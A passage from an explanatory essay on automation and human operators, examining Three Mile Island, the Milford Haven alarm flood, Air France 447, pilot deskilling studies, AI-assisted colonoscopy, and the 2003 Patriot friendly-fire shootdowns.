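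The flood of alarms cannot explain everything that followed, because the relief valve stayed open long after the first rush. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285°F (141°C). But a slight leak had kept the pipe at around 200°F in normal running, so Zewe attributed the high temperature to heat left over from when the valve opened at the start of the accident. At 4:11 an alarm showed water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building, and the crew did not connect this with a leak from the cooling system.

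George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45, after the first rush. He was puzzled too, because he had never seen the water level so high with the pressure so low. This suggests that the crew had lost track of the situation, or had never known enough to understand it, and that more time by itself might not have been enough.

Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22, but the testimony conflicts on why. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked about that valve on a conference call. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but he also said that the crew could think of nothing else to try. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water. The Commission expected the radiation released to have a negligible effect on physical health, and estimated the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $2 billion.

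The Commission accepted that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. In Bainbridge's terms, the supervisors wrongly overruled the machine, which is the reverse of automation bias. Yet the same people believed the valve light for over two hours despite growing evidence against it, which comes close to automation bias.

### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. An electrical storm had disrupted several of its units about five hours earlier. In one of them, an outlet valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve and eventually spilled into the flare system, the pipework that carries waste gas to be burned. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

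*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists several causes. The control panel's graphics gave no overview of the process, and the operators responded less effectively because there were so many alarms. The company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and maintenance had been inadequate. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

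The regulator's investigators found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Eleven minutes is 660 seconds, so a new alarm arrived every

660 / 275 = 2.4 seconds.

If the two operators had divided the alarms perfectly, each would have had 4.8 seconds to read an alarm, decide whether it mattered and act on it, leaving no time to ask why liquid was still building up behind a valve that the screen showed as open.

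Milford Haven is a clear example of overload but a poor one of a sudden jump from idleness, because the crew had been coping with a disturbed plant since the morning. They also had hours to shut the unit down, whereas the operators at Davis-Besse had minutes to restore the water. The Milford Haven crew could have shut the unit down without knowing which valve had stuck, and the crew at Three Mile Island could have avoided the worst by leaving the emergency pumps alone. Both of these safe actions required hardly any diagnosis, but people who believe they are close to regaining control have a reason not to take them.

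### How one fault becomes a flood

An alarm usually goes off when one measurement crosses a set value, which may be sensible when nothing else is wrong. But when a pump stops, the flow through it falls, then the pressure downstream, then the level in the next vessel, while a temperature rises somewhere else, and each of these changes may have its own alarm. Equipment that shuts down to protect itself sets off more alarms, even though it is working as it should. A reading that hovers around its limit can trigger the same alarm repeatedly. The hundredth alarm may add almost nothing to what the operator could have learned from the first few.

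The operator still has to deal with each alarm, which typically sounds and flashes until someone acknowledges it, and this takes time away from diagnosis. Suppose that reading and acknowledging one alarm takes five seconds. The 275 alarms at Milford Haven would then have needed 1,375 seconds of work, but the two operators had only 1,320 seconds between them, so they would have fallen behind even if they had done nothing else. An operator can save time by silencing alarms without reading them. This is reasonable when most of them are redundant, but it may also silence the one alarm that would have explained the rest.

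Ranking alarms helps if only a few get the top rank. Under the British industry guide EEMUA 191, 5 per cent of alarms should be high priority, according to ABB, a maker of control systems. At that share, about 14 of the 275 alarms would have been high priority, or one every 48 seconds. That is still a lot, but two operators could have read them all. The share might be higher in a real emergency, because serious faults tend to set off serious alarms.

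### The limits, and how far plants kept to them

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems, in 1999, five years after Milford Haven. The International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. According to ABB, EEMUA 191 sets a long-term average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both documents to define an *alarm flood* as a period when alarms come faster than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

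Another supplier, Emerson, lists slightly looser typical targets for everyday running, at one or two alarms per operator every ten minutes. Its target for time spent in flood is less than 1 per cent, and it treats anything above 5 per cent as a reason to act. The two operators at Milford Haven each faced about 125 alarms every ten minutes, against a limit of ten.

The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing from the energy industry's professional body, compared EEMUA's recommendations with figures from four groups of plants:

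| | Daily alarms (average) | Standing alarms (average) | Most alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA's recommendation | 144 | 9 | 10 |
| Oil and gas plants | 1,200 | 50 | 220 |
| Petrochemical plants | 1,500 | 100 | 180 |
| Power plants | 2,000 | 65 | 350 |
| Other plants | 900 | 35 | 180 |

A day has 144 ten-minute periods, so the recommended average is one alarm in each. The power plants had about 14, so even their average rate was above IChemE's threshold for a flood. Standing alarms stay on, and operators with a hundred of them have to remember which ones they can ignore, much as Zewe did with the hot drain pipe. These figures are at least 15 years old and describe how plants performed in the years after the guide appeared, not today. EEMUA has since revised its advice, most recently in the fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

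The last column of the table also suggests that the flood of alarms was not solely to blame. The peak for power plants was 350 alarms in ten minutes, while the rate at Milford Haven before the explosion works out at 250. Floods of that size were evidently a known part of running a power plant, and very few can have ended in disaster. Most of the time the automatic protection deals with the fault, and the operators only have to wait for the alarms to stop. A flood becomes dangerous when it hides a fault that the equipment will not correct automatically.

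### Bad displays or automation?

One could object that these accidents have little to do with automation. A light that shows a valve's power instead of its position is badly designed, even in a plant run largely by hand. The Commission's findings give this view a good deal of support. It found that the control panel was huge and that some key indicators were placed where operators could not see them. Its members all agreed that a few fairly inexpensive improvements would have made the accident much easier to manage.

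The Commission also judged the operators' training greatly deficient and their procedures confusing. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had warned in a memo that operators had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling in a similar accident at Davis-Besse in 1977. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but the company sent none. The Three Mile Island crew are therefore weak evidence that skill fades under automation, because nobody had properly taught them how to handle this kind of accident.

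But the Commission also asked why the control room was so bad, and its answer involves automation. Regulators and the industry had concentrated on the largest accidents, such as a break in a huge cooling pipe, which need such a fast response that the equipment has to handle them automatically. Smaller leaks, which develop slowly enough for people to handle, received much less study. The Commission suggests that "perhaps" the panel was poor because its designers had been thinking about accidents in which operators have no time to do much. It thought the same room might be adequate for normal operation. The operators were left with the accidents that nobody had analysed well, and a panel that worked best when they had little to do. This is very close to Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks.

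The objection is therefore right about what confused the operators, and probably right about the cheapest remedy. It explains less well why such displays stayed in use until an emergency revealed their faults. Neither investigation could determine how much automation contributed, because that would require comparing these plants with similar ones that people ran more directly.

A better display still relies on automation. If software suppresses unimportant alarms, its designers have to decide mostly in advance which ones are unimportant. This works well for familiar faults. If a pump has stopped, for example, the operator does not need a separate alarm for the low flow through it. But the crew at Three Mile Island faced a combination of small failures they had never met in operation or in training. A filter built on the same assumptions as that training might have hidden the high temperature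 in the drain pipe along with everything else.

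## The cockpit: Air France 447

Pilots who can't explain a fault have to keep the airliner flying while they look for the cause, whereas a refinery crew can usually shut the unit down. In the early hours of 1 June 2009, two Air France co-pilots failed to do either task. Their Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after its autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The instrument fault that started the emergency had cleared after about a minute. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report* (2012) after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

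### From cruise to impact

The captain was 58 and had almost 11,000 flying hours. One co-pilot was 37 and had about 6,500 hours, and the other was 32 and had about 2,900. In the six months before the flight, the younger co-pilot had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs. Long-haul pilots spend most of their time in cruise, with the autopilot on.

That night the autopilot held the aircraft at 35,000 feet while an automatic throttle held its speed. The pilots watched the weather radar, tried to log on to air traffic control in Dakar, and discussed whether the air was too warm to climb out of the cloud. At about 2:00 a.m. (UTC) the younger co-pilot, who was in charge of the controls, briefed the older one, and the captain left to rest. At 2:06 the younger co-pilot warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence. Two minutes later the pilots turned slightly left, probably to avoid bad weather,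 and then slowed a little. They were busier than the operators at Davis-Besse, but nobody was flying by hand.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a loud warning, and then the automatic throttle disconnected too. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow and measure the aircraft's speed. Within two seconds the aircraft had rolled 8 degrees to the right. The younger co-pilot took the controls. He pushed the stick almost fully from side to side and also pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly about five seconds after the disconnection, and at 11 seconds the older co-pilot said, "we've lost the speeds."

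A wing stalls when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The wing loses lift because the air no longer flows smoothly over it. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In the thin air at cruising altitude, an airliner flies close to the angle at which it would stall, so there is little room for error.

The nose rose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. Climbing that fast uses up speed. At Mach 0.8 the aircraft was moving at roughly 240 metres per second, and it eventually gained about 3,000 feet (914 metres). If the engines had exactly balanced the drag, the climb alone would have slowed it to

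√(240² − 2 × 9.8 × 914) ≈ 200 metres per second.

It lost more than that, because drag increases with the angle of attack.

The older co-pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The younger man lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept rising. One of the speed displays became accurate again 31 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. At 46 seconds the stall warning started again, and this time it lasted 54 seconds. Pilots are expected to react within a few seconds by lowering the nose, which would still have worked. The younger co-pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

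The captain came back 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was dropping at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, and its angle of attack was over 40 degrees. He had 166 seconds left before impact and had seen none of what led up to this. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, but none of the three ever mentioned a stall.

### What the crew had to work out

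The flight computers had detected that several speed readings had dropped at once, but did not display this to the crew. The screen that lists faults showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thinks could lead a crew to worry about flying too fast. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but no message pointed to it. Both co-pilots had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months. In that exercise the speed readings had disagreed without triggering any fault messages, so it looked quite different from what they now saw.

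The controls had changed as well. In an Airbus, computers normally override any input that would stall the aircraft. Without reliable airspeed readings, they switched to a mode called *alternate law*, which lacked this protection. The stick's sideways movements now acted directly on the control surfaces, so the aircraft needed constant small corrections to stay level. It would roughly hold its vertical path if the pilot left the stick alone. Apart from making the sideways corrections and adding some thrust, the crew needed to do very little. But pilots hardly ever flew by hand at that height. The co-pilots had practised for stalls at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

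The stall warning was misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stopped, even though the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the younger co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which was the wrong action, and the warning stopped again.

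Another alert, for leaving the assigned altitude, sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The *flight director*, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times. When the long stall warning began, the bars indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

### Startle, awareness, skill and warnings

*Startle* is an involuntary reaction to a sudden event that can make a person's movements too large and disrupt their thinking for a few seconds. The BEA attributes the younger co-pilot's first abrupt inputs to startle, and the crew's surprise partly to the contrast between the alarm and a quiet stretch of cruise, when people concentrate less. This initial reaction is the part of the accident that best fits the paradox of automation. The BEA could not establish why he kept pulling back on the stick, but suggests that he may have been concentrating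 on the roll or carrying out an earlier wish to climb into clear sky.

He may also have thought that the aircraft was going too fast. The rushing air and shaking of a stall can feel like excessive speed, which pilots also learn to fear. He reduced thrust shortly before the long stall warning, and 51 seconds after it began he said he had the impression that they "have speed" and set the engines to idle. At 2:10 the pilots knew their height, speed and weather reasonably well, although accounts of the crash often describe them as out of the loop. They lost track of the situation after they took over, while one was struggling with the stick and the other was reading out fault messages.

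Poor coordination made this worse. The captain had implied that the younger co-pilot was his deputy, but the older one soon took the lead without anyone saying so. On this Airbus, one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving the stick. The older man told his colleague to descend but gave him no target, then went back to looking for the fault.

The younger co-pilot's handling was too rough for that altitude, but it is not clear that his skill had faded. The BEA criticised the fact that pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, so there was not much skill to lose. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly had little relevant practice to begin with.

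In earlier incidents with blocked probes, pilots had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, and none had used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. The BEA therefore thought that other crews might well have ignored the first, brief warning as this one did. But the crews in the earlier incidents had stayed close to their flight path and landed safely. On Air France 447, the confusion led to a crash only because the aircraft also made a sustained climb. The warnings and displays then made the climb's consequences harder to recognise.

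### The court cases

The BEA does not assign blame, but the French courts considered whether Airbus and Air France were criminally liable. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but an appeal ruling sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court accepted that the companies had made some careless errors but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash. Prosecutors appealed. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

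The court set out its reasons in *Les fautes retenues* (2026). It found that Airbus had underestimated how serious a loss of airspeed was, had been slow to inform airlines, and should have provided a message explaining the fault within seconds. It also faulted Airbus for not introducing a new stall recovery procedure before the accident. It found that Air France had not trained its pilots properly and had made poor use of reports from its own crews, who had repeatedly met the same icing in 2008 and 2009. In the court's view, each of these failings certainly contributed to the deaths, though indirectly. It rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the crash. Claims Journal reported that the court held the companies "solely culpable", which goes further than the court's own summary.

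The court and the BEA disagree on two points. The BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" to recover the aircraft when the captain returned, at about 35,000 feet, but the court cites experts who said it was still recoverable at that height. The BEA also considered it impossible to train pilots for every form of airspeed loss, since the fault can produce many combinations of messages. The court treated the lack of suitable training as negligence. The two views on training are partly compatible, because an airline that can't rehearse every version of a fault can still teach its pilots to hold a safe attitude and thrust in all of them.

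Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus (2026) objected that the verdict contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the 2019 decision to drop the case. Air France said its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", quoted in Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*.

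The earlier incidents support both sides. Other crews with the same displays and similar training survived, which suggests that this pilot's inputs made the difference. But those crews did not use the recommended procedure either, and the BEA says the manufacturer, the airline and the regulators had considered the risk under control because that procedure existed.

### How fast pilots lose their skills

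Researchers have tested pilots to find out how quickly skill fades, which one accident cannot show. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well. But they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of where they were and recognising that something was wrong.

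*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same difference in working airline pilots. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, each flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing in a full flight simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot followed their instructions but offered no advice.

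The pilots handled the aircraft fairly well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases on autopilot, 11 of 48 by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 by hand without it. The study was small, and these differences could have been due to chance.

They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which stores the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. All but one could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of the flight. Four pilots never set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one completed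 the exercise without such a mistake. Casner told Inside Science that it is "flat-out intellectual work" to build and update a mental picture of the flight.

The researchers also blocked the airspeed system, much as ice had on Air France 447, and switched off the fault warnings. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong, and 15 of the 16 eventually diagnosed it. But 15 also followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, which the Air France pilot did not do. Eight set off the warning no more than twice, but the others set it off four to 13 times. The comparison with the accident is imperfect, since a 747's stall warning shakes the control column in the pilot's hands, and these pilots knew they were in an experiment.

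The researchers also sampled the pilots' thoughts, as Casner and Schooler had done earlier. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the automation is on lose the ability to follow it when the automation is off. This may be right, but some people may be more distractible and worse at both tasks from the start. The study had only 16 volunteers. It also had no earlier scores for them, so it shows which skills are weak but not how fast they declined.

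Even so, the study makes the usual worry about pilots forgetting how to handle the controls look slightly misplaced. An hour of hand-flying with the flight director on will do little for navigation or diagnosis, and neither will rehearsing the same few failures. Pilots who said their regular training included puzzling instrument readings did no better in any of the three instrument failures tested. The researchers suspect that the training covered only a few familiar faults.

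### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The same question arises when doctors use AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).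 The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

The study cannot establish that AI deskills doctors, though the result got a lot of attention as evidence that it does. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes that winter might explain the drop. One such change was a heavier workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which may partly be a return to normal after an unusually good spell.

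Deskilling also doesn't easily explain the results of the examinations with AI. Their detection rate was 25.3 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors had lost so much skill in three months that the AI did not make up for it, or something else had lowered the rate both with and without AI. The second seems at least as likely, given that the doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

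If the drop is real, it may be a change of habit more than a loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on the AI are less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on. Doctors might lose a habit of waiting for the marker after a few days without it, but they would need longer to rebuild a lost skill. The researchers did not follow anyone long enough to tell which had happened.

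Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a reply also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as checking hidden folds of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals schedule regular sessions without AI and measure performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors respond on the same pages that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and they call for better trials.

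A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in detection without AI, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. It followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. It was not a randomised trial either. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI, and suggested that the AI's markers might distract them with trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small and that differences between the patients more likely explained the result.

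The AI does seem to help while it is on. In a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, it raised detection among doctors of all skill levels (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Deskilling would harm patients mainly when the system was off or missed something. The Polish study is a good reason to run a proper trial, but for now it gives little reason to stop using the AI.

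### Training since the crash, and the safety record

The BEA made 41 recommendations after the accident, including changes to pilot training, simulators, cockpit displays and the way a captain hands over to a deputy. A 2013 US Federal Aviation Administration rule required airlines, from 2019, to train pilots to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings. Earlier stall exercises had usually ended at the approach to a stall.

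This fills a gap, since the Air France co-pilots had never practised what they needed to do. It is less clear whether it prepares pilots for the startle of a real failure. The BEA points out that pilots in a simulator more or less know which failures are coming, so they learn the response without the shock. An instructor can vary the timing and the fault, but pilots who come for a day of emergencies will still expect one.

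The safety gain that Strauch reported for the United States also occurred worldwide as automation spread through the cockpit. The statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that passengers' worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Automation, better equipment and better training all contributed to this nearly 40-fold improvement.

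Air France 447 is a poor argument for less automation. The aircraft's computers would have prevented the stall if their normal protections had been working, and pilots had come to rely on those protections. One lesson is to build protections that keep working when a few sensors fail. Another is to have pilots fly by hand more often. They will probably hold their speed a little less accurately than the autopilot on thousands of ordinary flights, though, and most of them will never need the extra skill.

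## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Air France pilots had to take over flying when their automation disconnected. In a missile battery, the automation may keep working while the crew has to decide very quickly whether to let it fire. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system twice shot down friendly aircraft, killing two British airmen and an American pilot.

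### How a battery engages a target

According to *Patriot*, a profile of the system by the think tank CSIS, a typical battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. Two people run the engagement from the control station, which is a van. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows its path, called a track, and classifies the object as an aircraft or a type of missile. The crew adds what it knows from elsewhere, such as which friendly aircraft are due, and applies the rules on when it may fire.

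*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for firing Patriot's interceptors. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can abort the interceptor in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. His main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement.

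Engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft and ambiguous tracks. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it officially advised crews not to use automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for people to manage each step. The Army saw the mode's apparent success as a reason to keep relying on it.

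### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the battery sent a signal requesting identification and got no reply. The crew then launched in self-defence, which the rules allowed it to do without asking permission.

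The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fit them. The inquiry thought the Army should have set much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado did not reply because its *identification friend or foe* (IFF) device, which military aircraft carry to answer such signals automatically, had a fault. This was most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could check one encrypted code but had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure might have stopped the aircraft from answering either check.

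The crew was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had no data link showing the wider air traffic.

The British inquiry reported that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may have different starting points, since neither source specifies one. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable because its investigators had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

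### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put their launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to US Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre above it accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected what it took for a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors.

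Hawley describes the order differently. In his account, the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, said "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. According to the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version than to a plain order to fire.

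The accounts also differ on what the crews were looking at. Central Command says they mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says radar interference had created a false track where there was no missile. In his account, the interceptor, which uses its own seeker to steer in the last part of its flight, found White's aircraft while searching for a ballistic missile. If he is right, the crews may never have known that an aircraft was there, and sending an identification query to the track would have given them no information.

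False tracks were a familiar problem. In an account included in the AI Incident Database, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot unit described operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real. The Register (2004) reported that a technician from the manufacturer once ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot.

The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If each battery wrongly reports a missile once in a hundred times and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together only once in ten thousand. But if the same interference or software fault causes both to err, the second report adds almost no evidence to the first.

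### Boredom, trust and drills

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

They concluded that Patriot's operators had gradually become supervisors of an automatic process, while the Army still trained and staffed the job as before. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

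According to Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) in *The Human Side of Automation*, trainees got little practice at deciding what to do in a particular situation. Operators need that skill as well as the facts and rules of air defence, which trainees learned in a classroom, and the controls, which they learned in a simulator. The Army's own investigators called the resulting training "rote drills". Crews could become fast and accurate at these drills without ever having to doubt what was on the screen.

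The evidence for this part of the diagnosis is good, but there is much less evidence that boredom played a part. Vane's remark describes the job in general, and the published accounts do not record what either crew had been doing in the few hours before it fired. More importantly, the Patriot crews noticed the symbols promptly and believed them, whereas Mackworth's volunteers overlooked double jumps of a pointer. This looks more like automation bias than a vigilance decrement, and a rested crew with the same training might well have fired too.

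Other investigators reached conclusions similar to those of Hawley, who might be expected to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right because he had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992. The British inquiry also criticised the training to trust the system. It listed this as one of eight contributory factors, which included the rules for firing, the missing communications and the route planners' failure to allow for the batteries. Central Command, however, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

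The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, named three shortcomings. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units did not share enough information. Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to defending against a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq did not involve one.

The Board's figures show why the last point matters. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook just one sortie in 20,500 for a missile, it would produce

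41,000 / 20,500 = 2

false targets. Two of its 11 engagements would then be mistakes, or 18 per cent, which was the actual record of the American units. (This counts both shootdowns as misread aircraft, which Hawley disputes for the second.) With the same two errors in an attack by 900 missiles, the share would be 2 in 902, or about 0.2 per cent. The same equipment can therefore deserve a crew's trust in one war and not in another.

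### Was the human veto real?

American policy required "positive human control" over such weapons. Hawley says that nobody clearly defined the term, and that officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. That delay would probably have saved both men aboard. The Patriot crew could have prevented the launch, but almost everything it had been taught and could see gave it reason to fire.

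It is not obvious what else the crew could have checked in a minute. They had already tried IFF, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the threat. Calling headquarters through the other battery might have used up most of that time without producing an answer. They could have asked whether Iraq was likely to have such a missile, or whether friendly aircraft might be returning that way. Someone who had thought about those questions beforehand could have answered them quickly, but the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats, not on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms.

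The most useful check was to keep watching the track, but a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar, and each second of waiting would have left less time to stop it. A better-trained crew would have known how long it could safely wait, but crews taught to engage early had little reason to learn this.

In the F/A-18 shootdown, the human veto came closer to existing in name only. If Hawley's account is right, the tactical director thought he would decide first whether to prepare the launchers and then whether to fire, but the standby arrangement had merged the two decisions, so he gave up his veto without knowing it. Someone could still have aborted the interceptors in flight. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to do so and recommended reprimanding the director. Hawley considers this hindsight, and Central Command announced no disciplinary action.

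### The cost of deciding slowly

Requiring a person to approve every shot would also put lives at risk. None of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths. Coalition commanders had worried that such missiles might carry chemical warheads. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission, and he thinks the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Despite his criticisms, Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a mass attack, in which people who insisted on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed.

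One can state the trade-off roughly as follows. Let *p* be the share of the computer's missile reports that are genuine, *M* the expected loss from ignoring a real missile, and *F* the expected loss from firing at a false one. Firing on every report is better than ignoring every report when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

In Iraq, *p* turned out to be 9/11, which makes firing better unless *F* is more than four and a half times *M*. That is a strong case for automatic fire against a missile that might hit a crowded camp. But all nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles. The only target that American crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. An anti-radiation missile mainly threatens a radar and the people near it, so the case for firing at once on the Tornado was much weaker, especially as a few more seconds of watching could have improved the estimate of *p*.

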